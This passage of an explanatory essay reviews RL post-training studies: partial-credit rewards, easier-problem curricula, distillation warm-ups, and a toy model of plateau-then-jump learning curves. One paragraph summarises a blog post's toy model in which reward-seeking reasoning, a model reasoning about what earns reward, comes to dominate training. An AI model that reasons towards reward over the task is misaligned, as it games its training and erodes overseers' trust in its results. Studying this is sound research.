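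Per-test rewards are harder to exploit, but they can mislead too. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the full-pass reward on 3,521 ordinary programming problems, using three base models. In the main comparison, on a 7-billion-parameter model, the per-test reward led to faster improvement at first, but the lead disappeared. Pass@1 on held-out problems ended at 40.9%, against 40.6% for the full-pass reward, and pass@16 at 55.6%, against 57.6%. Only 97 training problems were solvable by one run and not the other, and these were split almost evenly between the two. Li and colleagues also tried the staged recipe, with 256 steps on the per-test reward followed by 512 on the full-pass reward. It reached 40.6% pass@1 and 57.8% pass@16, practically the same as using the full-pass reward throughout.

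The failures did earn different scores, and among groups whose scores were not all the same, 77.5% contained at least three different values. To test the effect of the updates, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which all 16 attempts had failed and obtained a correct program for each from a stronger model. One small GRPO update on the failed attempts barely raised the likelihood of the correct program. When they added a reworded version of that program to the group, the original's likelihood rose clearly under either reward.

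Li and colleagues' explanation is that the score often ranks failures in the wrong order. In one problem, the task was to compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the cells into one huge number and then divided, and it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another used a sound method but contained a mistake and passed fewer tests. GRPO reinforced the first program, which was a dead end, and discouraged the second, which needed a small repair. They had a language model sort the failures into fixable programs and dead ends. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one dead end had a positive advantage while at least one fixable program had a negative one.

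The evidence has weak points. A language model did the sorting, and a program can become more correct without getting closer to the one solution used as the reference. The effect of one update also doesn't establish the combined effect of hundreds. But the training results don't depend on this evidence, and they show that the Manufactoria recipe does not carry over to programming in general.

A likely reason is that all HAS puzzles share one construction. An improvement on one string, such as a correct fallback after a partial match, helps with every other string, so small gains accumulate across the training set. Ordinary programming problems need different algorithms, and a trick that earns partial credit on one may be useless on another. The model could also already solve most of the problems in the comparison, so a warm-up had less room to help. Even so, neither run solved 774 of the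 training problems, and partial credit did not lead to solutions for them.

### Changing where the model starts

The HAS run had only one starting point. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. Their simplest task was to produce a particular 14-word film quotation. They fine-tuned some copies of each model to make the quotation more likely and others to make it almost impossible, and left a third set unchanged. Then they trained all the copies with RL.

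The sparse reward paid out only if the output contained the exact quotation, with a deduction for extra text. The graded reward used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. If D is that distance and n is the length of the longer text, the reward is 1 − D/n. The unchanged models produced the quotation this often, in 10,000 samples each:

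| Model | Before RL | After sparse reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With the sparse reward, Qwen2-7B stayed flat for about 40 steps and then quickly converged. The curve is a smaller version of the one in the HAS run, and here the model certainly had successes to amplify from the start. Clay and colleagues say that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely" under the sparse reward, but their table gives a final rate of 10.0%, a twentyfold increase. This looks more like unfinished amplification. The copies whose starting rate had been raised to between 8% and 43% all ended above 92% with the sparse reward. The suppressed copies stayed at zero under both rewards.

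The graded reward clearly helped the two small models. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model, or behaviour that it almost never produces. Qwen3-8B, in the last row of the table, fits that conclusion poorly. It never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, which puts its rate below about 0.03%, and the graded reward had no effect on it. Every unchanged model that learned the quotation already produced it before training, even if only once in a few hundred tries.

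Edit distance is probably a poor guide when the output is still far from the quotation. Two unrelated English sentences share many letters in the same order by chance, so a small change in the score is weak evidence that the words are getting closer. The score also barely separates a near match from an exact one, since the quotation has 68 characters and a version with one wrong letter still scores 0.985. Clay and colleagues suspect this is why the copies with a raised starting rate matched the quotation less often after training on the graded reward than on the sparse one. A final stage of training that rewarded only exact matches might have fixed this, but they did not try one.

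### When the reward contains the answer

Their other task was a single problem from the 2025 AIME: count the pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two lines, with 67 on one and 51 on the other. Both lines include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

For the graded reward, a language model with 32 billion parameters read each attempt and checked it for five milestones:

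| Milestone | Credit |
|---|---|
| Sets up a correct algebraic approach | 0.05 |
| Finds how x and y must be related | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 | 0.10 |
| Counts the solutions on at least one line | 0.15 |
| Subtracts the double-counted origin | 0.25 |

The credits added up to 0.6, and later steps earned more than earlier ones because equal credits might teach a model to complete three steps and stop. A final answer of 117 earned 1 and an answer of 118 earned 0.6, regardless of the reasoning. Clay and colleagues also deducted points for going in circles and for leaving out the final answer.

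The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved the problem in 5 of 128 attempts (3.9%) before training. It solved it in 13 after training with the sparse reward, and in 118 (92.2%) after training with the graded reward. A shortage of successes can't fully explain this difference, because at the starting rate nearly half of all groups of 16 would contain a correct attempt, and Qwen2-7B had learned its quotation from a slightly lower rate.

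The quotation result involves very little discovery, because the reward function contains the text and gives a higher reward as the output gets closer to it. The AIME result is less clear-cut. Any checker for a mathematics problem contains the answer, but an ordinary one only marks a response right or wrong. This one also contained a worked solution, the most likely mistake and the credit for each step. Clay and colleagues found that the trained model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the worked solution used in their fine-tuning, so it did more than copy. But they trained and tested on the same problem, so the result doesn't show that the model learned a method it could use on another one. It also doesn't count as a new procedure in the sense used here, since the model could already solve the problem about once in 26 tries.

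The Manufactoria tests reveal much less about the solution. They specify which tapes a program should accept but not how to build it, and the trained model also had to handle strings it had not seen. The HAS result is therefore better evidence of discovery than the AIME result, though both depend on partial credit.

The suppressed copy of the AIME model got stuck in much the same way as in the illustration. With the graded reward, its average score climbed steadily to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at 0%. Clay and colleagues interpret the rise as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is the most an attempt can earn without the correct answer, and simply answering 118 earns it too. Either way, the model was already earning all the available partial credit and could improve only by writing the correct answer, which fine-tuning had made almost impossible.

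### A puzzle family that stayed at zero

Sun and colleagues found the same limit with PREPEND, the harder family, on which the warm-up never produced a full pass. The per-test reward rose modestly and soon levelled off, and switching to the full-pass reward would have left no successes to reinforce.

The rules of the game suggest how this could happen. Painters write only at the end of the tape, so putting BR at the beginning of a red-and-blue tape has to be done indirectly. One solution is to paint a yellow marker at the end, followed by B and R. The program then moves each original piece from the front to the back until it reaches the marker, and removes the marker. A program that lacks any part of this plan gets almost nothing right.

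A much simpler program paints BR at the end. It gives the wrong result for nearly every tape, but the right one for the empty tape, BR, BRBR and other repetitions of BR, because adding BR to either end of these produces the same tape. A model could therefore earn a little credit by appending BR and then find no small change that earns more. This would match the curve, though it is a guess about what the model wrote.

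Sun and colleagues conclude that whether a warm-up works depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the task family. The PREPEND result also shows that an automatic score with partial credit is not enough to make a task learnable when the model always fails it at first. There are many intermediate programs for HAS, each handling a few more tapes than the last, while PREPEND may have a gap between such programs. The experiment doesn't show whether a larger model, or the same model with a better reward, would cross that gap.

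### Partial credit on longer tasks

Better rewards do exist for some tasks. Fu and colleagues tested theirs on generated word problems in which the answer depends on a chain of quantities. For each problem, a judge model counted how many steps of the reference solution an attempt had reached. Here are the success rates of Qwen3-1.7B after equal amounts of training:

| Reward | Short chains | Medium chains | Long chains |
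|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Correct answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical soundness of each part | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Steps reached, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Steps reached, one score per quarter of the attempt | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Partial credit made little difference on short chains but a large difference on medium chains. Rewarding sound logic in each part did no better than rewarding only the answer, and did much worse on short chains. An attempt can be logically flawless without making progress towards the answer, so this reward gives failed attempts different scores without guiding the model towards a solution.

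Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on hard mathematics problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts. With answers limited to about 4,000 tokens, its success rate was zero, so the whole training signal came from intermediate steps. When they then allowed 16,000 tokens, the trained model did better than models trained with any of the competing methods. The zero was partly due to the token limit, which cut off many attempts, and with 8,000 tokens the base model solved 0.4% of the problems. The method also needs a full reference solution for every problem, which here came from a stronger model, so it relies on existing knowledge much as the AIME experiment did.

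In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used partial credit at a much larger scale. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out computing tasks by typing commands in a Linux terminal, sometimes over hundreds of turns. Each task has a set of assertions, which are separate checks on the final result. The reward is the number of assertions passed divided by 20, whatever the total for that task. They chose a count over a fraction because harder tasks have more assertions. Passing 10 of 20 therefore earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1.

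On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of 89 test tasks, the model rose from 49.4% before RL to 64.0% at its best checkpoint. An earlier run with an all-or-nothing reward rose only from 43.8% to 47.2%, but it also used different training tasks and a different starting model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment isolates the effect of the reward. Here too, partial credit alone was not enough. When they used the graded reward with GRPO instead of PPO, the training reward showed no trend, and the model solved 46 of the 89 test tasks at both step 10 and step 20, compared with 50 at step 10 of the PPO run.

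The main run showed neither a plateau at zero nor a jump. The average reward climbed from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, while the test score continued to improve. A cap on the reward may partly explain the levelling-off, since half of the training tasks have four assertions or fewer and can't earn more than 0.2. The average attempt already passed about five assertions at the start of training, so the run doesn't test whether partial credit can help a model that starts at zero.

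## Easier tasks and partial solutions as a route to hard ones

A graded reward only helps if someone can design a score that rises on the way to a full solution. Where no such score exists, a trainer can keep the all-or-nothing reward and use easier problems. If the model sometimes solves these, GRPO can reinforce the successful attempts. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, the gains may carry over to problems it has always failed.

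### A run that never left zero

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about RL on small clusters, Verma (2026) describes a first serious run without easier problems. Every attempt failed, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Verma concludes that RL cannot teach from scratch: "It can only amplify what the model already does sometimes."

Verma names neither the task nor the model, so readers can't judge how far out of reach the task was. The remedy was to start with an easier task and gradually increase the difficulty. A dashed curve in the book shows the reward rising after this change, but Verma gives no numbers and doesn't say whether the model ever solved the original task. The run is also missing from the book's main index of experiments. The curve may be a sketch, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the remedy worked.

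Verma's better evidence is a comparison of Qwen3-14B before and after RL, with 64 attempts at each of 30 mathematics problems. The base model solved 20 problems. The trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had missed. Verma calls this result decisive for that set-up but not a general law, which seems right given only 30 problems.

A model can also get a reward of zero because its attempts are cut off too early. In another of Verma's runs, on a number puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens ended every attempt before it reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts were cut off, and the average reward reached 2.96 out of about 3 without the help of easier puzzles.

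GRPO needs a success somewhere, so Verma's rule holds for a problem trained in isolation. But the success doesn't have to come from the hard problem.

### Finding a path in a star graph

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this with path-finding on star graphs, a puzzle whose difficulty they could set exactly. A star graph has a centre node with several arms, each a chain of nodes. The model gets the edges in shuffled order and the numbers of the centre node and the node at the end of one arm, and must write out the path between those two nodes. If the centre is 4 and one arm runs through 2 to 7, the path to 7 is "4, 2, 7". A "5-by-5" graph has five arms and five nodes on each path, counting the centre.

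The target was the 10-by-10 graph, which has 90 edges. The base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The reward was 1 for the exact path and 0 for anything else. Prakash and Buvanesh ruled out training on worked examples because they wanted to know what RL could do alone.

The paper reports no pass@k for the base model on 10-by-10 graphs, so the claim that it never succeeds rests on the training runs, in which no attempt earned a reward. A run that reached the 1,000-step limit would have made at least 32,000 attempts. The sampling temperature was 0.6, which makes unusual outputs rarer than at the standard setting of 1, so a higher temperature might have produced a few successes.

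A model that picked an arm at random and followed it correctly would be right one time in ten, so the base model's success rate of zero means it must also be making mistakes while following the arm or garbling the answer. On 3-by-3 graphs, it succeeded about 20% of the time, less than the 33% it would get by following a random arm without mistakes. Much of what it lacked was the ability to follow a chain of edges reliably, which it could practise on small graphs.

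### Four algorithms without a signal

Prakash and Buvanesh first tried four training algorithms on 10-by-10 graphs alone. One was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Like GRPO, it provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails.

VinePPO tries to find out which steps of an attempt helped. It cuts the attempt into steps and estimates the value V of each intermediate point by letting the model finish from there several times, three in these runs, and averaging the rewards. The advantage of a step is then

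A(step) = V(after the step) − V(before the step).

If a step makes success more likely, the value goes up and training reinforces the step, even if the attempt fails. But if every continuation fails, the values before and after the step are both zero, and so is their difference. VinePPO can assign credit more precisely, but only when some continuations succeed.

Progress Rewards uses the same formula, except that a different policy, called the prover, writes the continuations. The standard prover here was the starting model, taking the best of four tries at each continuation. Four tries don't help a model that never succeeds, so this signal was zero too.

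A stronger prover should leave fewer step advantages at zero, so Prakash and Buvanesh tried two. The first was trained on 5-by-5 graphs and solved about 65% of 10-by-10 graphs. The second was trained on both sizes and solved about 85%. About 50% of the step advantages became nonzero with the first prover, and about 60% with the second. The model still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the available space.

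Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model in training. For example, a prover can make good use of a step that the weaker model can't continue from. Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the provers were also too strong. They too kept the best of four tries, and if the tries were independent, a prover with 65% accuracy would succeed 98.5% of the time from the start of a problem. A good step can barely raise a success rate that high, but a bad step can lower it a lot. Most of the training signal would then be penalties, and the model might write filler text to avoid them, because a meaningless step doesn't commit it to anything.

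Best-of-N-aware training rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage it to vary its answers. Prakash and Buvanesh set N to 8. If p is the chance that an attempt fails, the formula gives each success the weight

N·p^(N−1) / (1 − p^N)

and each failure a negative weight of size

N·(1 − p^(N−1)) / (1 − p^N).

The weight of a success grows without limit as p approaches 1, but there were no successes to weight. Prakash and Buvanesh cut the weight of failures from about 7 to 3 to keep training stable. With a weak KL penalty, the answers grew longer and turned into repetition. With a penalty that started strong and then weakened, training was stable but the model learned nothing.

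They blame large negative updates and expect a more capable base model to avoid them because its failures would carry smaller weights. Their formula doesn't support that reason, since with N = 8 the weight of a failure stays between 7 and 8 whatever the failure rate. A more likely cause is that there were no successes to counter the failures, so the model only learned what to avoid.

All four algorithms solved the 3-by-3 graphs, and VinePPO needed fewer steps than Dr. GRPO to do so, so the implementations worked. On the hard graphs, VinePPO and Progress Rewards ran about five times as long as the other two, in case they started learning late.

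These failures are consistent with the warm-up results in the Manufactoria experiment. Researchers call both kinds of reward "dense", but VinePPO and Progress Rewards estimate the chance of *complete* success, while the warm-up rewarded programs for passing some of their tests, even when no attempt passed all of them. None of the four algorithms used a reward for partial success, such as the share of correct nodes in the path.

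### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to plain Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data, mixing easier graphs with the 10-by-10 ones in equal proportions:

| Graphs added to the 10-by-10 ones | Edges per added graph | Result on new 10-by-10 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 | 20 | About 85% solved |
| 2-by-5 | 8 | No improvement |
| 5-by-2 | 5 | No improvement |
| All three | 5 to 20 | Model learns to solve them |

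In the two failed mixtures, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, the reward for solving all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones.

The model's written reasoning suggests why. After training with 2-by-5 graphs, it often explored two arms and then committed to an answer, which is enough when there are only two arms. After training with 5-by-2 graphs, it looked up an edge in the list and never learned to back out of a wrong arm. It didn't need to, because a two-node path from the centre to the destination can only be "centre, destination", so the model could get full marks by copying two numbers from the question.

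The habit of checking two arms can't fully explain the result for the 2-by-5 graphs. A model that correctly checked two of ten arms would find the destination one time in five, which would give Dr. GRPO plenty of successes to reinforce. The model must also have been making mistakes on the longer arms. Training on 5-by-5 graphs might have helped by making the model follow several arms in one attempt without losing track, but Prakash and Buvanesh didn't separate this from the effect of having more arms to choose from.

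The prover trained only on 5-by-5 graphs already solved about 65% of the 10-by-10 graphs. Adding 10-by-10 graphs to the training data raised this to about 85%, so most of the rise from zero came from transfer and only about 20 points from practice on the hard task. A model with a 65% success rate produces both successes and failures in about 88% of groups of five attempts, so by that stage ordinary RL can train on the hard graphs.

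The curve for the hard graphs could therefore start at zero and climb steeply even if the model discovered nothing on those graphs. It would have learned a method on smaller graphs, where Dr. GRPO works without help, and then applied it to the larger ones. Still, it would have learned the method without a teacher and solved graphs it had always failed, which a strict reading of "can only amplify" would not predict.

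Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in all the easier problems one has, to avoid having to choose the right difficulty. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that adding two unhelpful kinds of graph did not stop a helpful kind from working, since the full mixture contained the 5-by-5 graphs, which were already known to work. It doesn't show that a mixture will contain a helpful kind. In a large collection, the useful problems could also be too small a share of each batch to matter. Prakash and Buvanesh say that their results may not extend to mathematics or programming.

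### Two puzzle families of similar difficulty

On the star graphs, an easier problem could be too easy to help, but Sun and colleagues found a case in which difficulty wasn't the obstacle. They tested whether training on other Manufactoria families could replace the per-test warm-up for HAS, the family in which a program must find a given string on the tape. They trained the model on three basic families (START, APPEND and EXACT), then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS.

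REGEX and COMPR belong to the same difficulty tier. After training on REGEX, the model went on to solve nearly all HAS puzzles, but after training on COMPR, its success rate on HAS levelled off at a low value. The tiers are based on averages over four models, so COMPR may have been harder for Qwen3-4B. Even so, the difference in results is very large for two families with similar ratings.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns of colours, whereas a COMPR puzzle treats the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. HAS is a special case of pattern matching, since "contains BRRR" means "anything, then BRRR, then anything". The explanation seems reasonable, but "structure" needs a more exact definition, because all three families require the same kind of machine, a finite automaton. From that fact alone, one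 would have expected COMPR to help as well.

The programs do differ in how the robot moves between nodes:

| Family | Example | How the robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| HAS | The tape contains BRRR | Goes back to an earlier node when a partial match breaks |
| REGEX | One or more copies of RBR, then an optional B | Goes back to an earlier node for each new copy of RBR |
| COMPR | With B as 1 and R as 0, the number is at least 13 | After the first B, only moves forward |

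In COMPR, each new digit at least doubles the number read so far, so the running total can't return to an earlier value, and the answer is settled once the total reaches 13. A program can therefore be a small tree of cases. HAS and REGEX need loops because a match can break or repeat any number of times.

The base model seems to have been missing loops. In an example from Sun and colleagues, its program for BRRR rejects the robot at the first piece that doesn't fit, so it would miss a BRRR that comes later on the tape. Practice with REGEX would teach the model to send the robot back to an earlier node, but not which node to choose after a failed match.

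A guess based on the task descriptions alone would probably have favoured REGEX, since it is also about patterns. Sun and colleagues gave their explanation after seeing the curves, and the loop account also came after the fact. A single pair of families can't confirm either. If the loop account is right, ENDS, where the tape must end with a given string, should also work as a bridge, because it belongs to the same tier as HAS and needs the same fallbacks. The star graphs are another reason to be wary of guessing. One might reasonably have expected the 2-by-5 graphs to help because they have paths to follow, or the 5-by-2 graphs because they have several arms, but neither did.

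Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues offer a more useful definition of "related", in which an easier task is related to a harder one if learning it changes the part of the network that the harder one needs. In their small models, a success on any of the nine puzzle rules strengthened the same mechanism for switching tools. An experimenter can't identify related tasks from their descriptions, but can test for them with little compute by occasionally sampling the hard task while the model trains on the easier one. If successes start to appear, the easier task is helping.

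### The edge of competence

The best difficulty for intermediate problems is easier to study when all the problems are of one kind. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models were given arithmetic word problems, for example about the number of animals in a zoo, and the number of operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

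Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given enough attempts, this base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but it had almost no success with 15 to 20. They then ran GRPO on four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 and 17–20 operations.

On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of which range of problems was used for RL training. This matches what sceptics such as Yue and colleagues had found on standard benchmarks. However, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on that range and on harder problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard for the base model. Zhang and colleagues call the range between these extremes the model's "edge of competence".

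They suggest choosing problems that the model fails on a single try but solves at least once in k tries, and repeating the selection as the model improves. Applied to Manufactoria, this rule would reject every HAS puzzle at first, since the base model failed them all at k = 128. It would accept some REGEX puzzles, which the model could occasionally solve. HAS puzzles would enter the training data only after practice with REGEX had enabled the model to solve some of the HAS puzzles.

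Following the rule would not have revealed the problem with COMPR. A 20-operation word problem uses a longer chain of the same operations as a 12-operation one, so the easier problems are related to the harder ones by design. The same is true of 5-by-5 and 10-by-10 graphs. The study by Zhang and colleagues therefore shows how hard the intermediate problems should be once someone has found the right kind.

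In their other main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when even the easiest problems are out of reach. The pretraining data included problems of all lengths in one setting, A, but only two-operation problems in a second setting, B. They varied B's share of this data, then ran RL on an equal mixture of A and B at all lengths. When B made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer the skill to B during RL. With 1%, they learned to solve problems in B with up to 20 operations.

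The RL data in the failed runs included plenty of two-operation problems in setting B, so a supply of easy problems wasn't enough. Mixing in easier problems lets the model get its first success on those rather than on the hard ones, but only if it already has some ability to solve them. Prakash and Buvanesh state the same limit for their own method, and it is the part of Verma's rule that still holds.

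### Starting partway through a solution

A hard problem also gets easier if the model doesn't have to solve all of it. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time almost never completes the whole solution. If the prompt contains the first seven steps, only three remain, and one attempt in eight succeeds. Training can start with most of the solution in the prompt and include fewer steps as the model improves. Two methods from 2026, POPE by Qu and colleagues and PrefixRL by Setlur and colleagues, train models using partial solutions.

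Whether such a run is evidence of discovery depends on who wrote the opening. If a person or a stronger model wrote it, it may already contain the key idea, so the model only has to learn to complete the solution. Later success without the opening would show that the model had absorbed the method, but not that RL had found it. If the opening comes from one of the base model's own rare successes, it adds no outside information, but the base model could already solve the problem occasionally, so it wasn't a zero-success task.

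### Warm-up with a teacher

Distillation before RL brings in even more from outside the model. Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, studied *on-policy* distillation, in which the small model attempts a task itself and training pushes it, at every token it wrote, towards the token that a larger teacher model would have chosen there. This trains the small model on situations that follow its own mistakes, whereas copying the teacher's successful attempts would show it only situations that the teacher gets into.

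The students were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the teacher had 32 billion. The tasks came from two text-based simulations. ALFWorld has household chores, such as cooling an object and putting it away, and ScienceWorld has simple science experiments. After 40 steps of distillation, the student trained for 60 steps with GRPO and no teacher.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher provides a signal even when every attempt in a group fails, which is when GRPO has none. Qiao and colleagues tested both methods on such groups, at points where the teacher and student disagreed. One update of on-policy distillation raised the log-probability of the teacher's preferred token by 0.183 on average, compared with 0.004 for GRPO.

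The final results on ALFWorld's 134 "unseen" test tasks favour the combination, here for the 4-billion-parameter student:

| Training, 100 steps in total | Success rate |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation only | 53.5% |
| GRPO only | 86.6% |
| 40 steps of GRPO, then 60 more | 76.5% |
| Imitating the teacher's successful attempts, then GRPO | 87.8% |
| On-policy distillation, then GRPO | 96.7% |

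The second and third rows both describe 100 steps of GRPO, yet their results differ by ten points. The two-stage run used a different set of tasks in each stage, which may explain part of the gap. Chance may also have contributed. Distillation's lead over plain GRPO is also ten points, so its exact size is uncertain, but distillation came out ahead in both simulations.

Qiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the student's success rate after the warm-up, which shows how a good teacher can produce the first successes. If the teacher succeeds with probability p, and ε is the distillation loss summed over all tokens in an attempt, the student succeeds with probability at least p − √(ε/2). With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.02, the student succeeds at least 60% of the time. The bound is weak for long tasks because even a small loss per token adds up. With the same teacher, an average loss of only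 0.001 per token over a 1,000-token attempt gives ε = 1, and the guarantee drops to zero.

A higher starting success rate can't be the only benefit either. On ALFWorld's "seen" test tasks, the distilled student began the GRPO stage at 46.8%, behind the 56.0% of the student that had warmed up with GRPO. It then gained 41.8 points in 20 steps, while the other student gained 11.4. It may have improved more partly because it got stuck less. After distillation, only about 3% of its actions repeated a command that had already proved invalid, compared with about 7% after the GRPO warm-up. When Qiao and colleagues removed the teacher's advice at those repeated errors, the later gain shrank to 34.6 points, while removing a similar amount of advice at random left it at 42.0.

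These results don't test whether RL can discover a method from nothing, because the teacher supplied much of the early improvement and the base model could already solve 51.5% of the seen tasks at least once in eight tries. On-policy distillation is a practical way to get RL started, but its results are weaker evidence about discovery than those from the star graphs or the REGEX curriculum, where people chose the practice problems but never showed the model a solution.

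The run without a teacher is more informative on that point. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.3% of the seen test tasks at least once in 64 tries. After 100 steps of GRPO alone, its average success rate on a single try was 89.4%. So at least a fifth of the tasks must have gone from 64 failures to some success, although the model had trained on other tasks. The untrained model may have had a low success rate on some of these, since 64 failures on a task rule out only rates above about 4.6%. Even so, successes on some tasks clearly helped with others that the model had seemed unable to solve.

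## How amplifying rare successes produces a plateau and a jump

In the star-graph and REGEX experiments, practice on easier problems enabled a model to solve a task it had always failed. But if a model already solves a task once in several thousand attempts, amplifying those successes is enough to produce the same long plateau followed by a jump.

### A toy model with one rare strategy

This toy model leaves out almost everything about language models. Each attempt uses a winning strategy with probability p and otherwise fails. The same strategy solves every problem, so training on a success on one problem makes success on the others more likely. Training adjusts a single number, the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)), using GRPO with groups of G rollouts and a learning rate η.

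1. If exactly one rollout in a group succeeds, its advantage is √(G − 1) and that of each failure is −1/√(G − 1). For G = 16, these are the familiar 3.87 and −0.26.
2. Averaging over the group, the update raises z by η√(G − 1)/G.
3. When p is far below 1/G, a group contains a success with probability of about Gp, and almost never contains two. All other groups contribute nothing. The average step therefore raises z by η√(G − 1) × p.
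4. While p is small, adding a small amount δ to z multiplies p by about 1 + δ, so p grows by p × δ per step.

Putting the last two steps together gives

dp/dt = c·p², with c = η√(G − 1),

where t counts training steps. One factor of p is there because successes are rare. The other is there because each success multiplies the current rate by a fixed factor, which adds very little when the rate is tiny. The solution is

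t = (1/c) × (1/p₀ − 1/p),

where p₀ is the starting rate. From p₀ = 0.01%, reaching 0.1% takes 9,000/c steps, and the entire climb takes about 10,000/c. So about 90% of the wait passes while p is still below 0.1%, and about 99% while it is below 1%. Halfway through the wait, the success rate has only doubled, to 0.02%. On a plot from 0 to 100%, the line looks perfectly flat and then shoots up, although the same rule applies at every step and the strategy never changes.

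This growth is faster than exponential. If every step multiplied the odds of success by the same factor, a model climbing from a 0.01% success rate to 90% would spend only about 40% of the steps below 1%. The other 60% would appear on the plot as a gradual rise. For a very long plateau and a very short jump, the factor itself has to grow during training, and it does because rare successes make further successes more common.

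### What the toy model leaves out

The most important assumption is that all problems share one strategy. The HAS run used 742 training puzzles. If each puzzle had needed its own strategy, a success would have helped only that puzzle, and under the toy model's rule the plateau would have lasted 742 times as long. Success rates would also have risen at different times for different puzzles, depending on their starting rates, so the average would have climbed gradually instead of jumping.

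*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses another toy model to study reward-seeking reasoning, a strategy shared across tasks in which a model thinks about what will earn reward. In the toy model, this reasoning can start out rarer than other reasoning and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it disappears is close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes.

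The square in the equation also depends on the optimiser. Language-model training usually relies on an adaptive optimiser, which divides each update by the typical size of recent ones, so rare updates count for more. A rough calculation then gives growth proportional to p^1.5 instead of p². The plateau remains, since a model starting at 0.01% would still spend 68% of the wait below 0.1% and 90% below 1%.

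Finally, c can change, because a model can become easier to train without getting better at the task. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from training on conversational quality, where another model judges the answers. The developers rewrote the reasoning in the worked examples that the model imitated before RL, making it shorter and less formulaic. The score at the start of RL did not change, but it then rose much faster under the same RL recipe. Two models with the same starting score can therefore take different amounts of time to reach the jump.

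### Zero successes before training, dozens during it

The toy model needs a success rate above zero, and Qwen3-4B could have one on HAS despite its pass@128 of 0%. If that measurement covers all 100 test puzzles, it includes 12,800 failed attempts. The chance of failing every time, (1 − p)^12,800, falls to 5% at p = 0.0234%, so these failures only put the average success rate below about 0.023%. This bound assumes independent samples, but it holds even if some puzzles are easier than others, because uneven rates with the same average make failing every time less likely.

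An average success rate of 0.01% is well below this limit. A model with that rate would fail all 12,800 attempts 28% of the time. Training makes more than 12,800 attempts in 17 steps, so it would produce about one success every 13 steps, or about 35 over the 450-step plateau, even if the rate never improved. A model can therefore show no successes at pass@128 and still have some during training, as long as training and evaluation sample from it in similar ways.

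But the plateau began after the warm-up, so the base model's rate is only indirectly relevant. The toy model should start from the rate at the switch to the full-pass reward, which Sun and colleagues put below 0.01% in one place and below 1% in another. The table uses a starting rate of 0.01% and a value of c that makes the climb to 90% take 450 steps. It uses exact averages for groups of 16, because the simple formula fails once groups often contain several successes.

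| Full-pass rate | Share of the time | Steps | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 90% | 403 | about 80 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 9% | 41 | about 80 |
| 1% to 10% | 1% | 5 | about 100 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.4% | 2 | about 750 |

In each of the first two rows, it takes 80 successes to raise the success rate tenfold. The model collects the first 80 in 403 steps and the next 80 in 41. In the third row, it collects about 100 in five steps.

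To fit the 450 steps, each early success has to raise the success rate on all puzzles by about 3%. That seems plausible for puzzles that share one construction, but it is an assumption. An experimenter with the saved checkpoints could test it by applying the update from a single successful group and measuring how much more likely the model becomes to write known correct programs for other strings.

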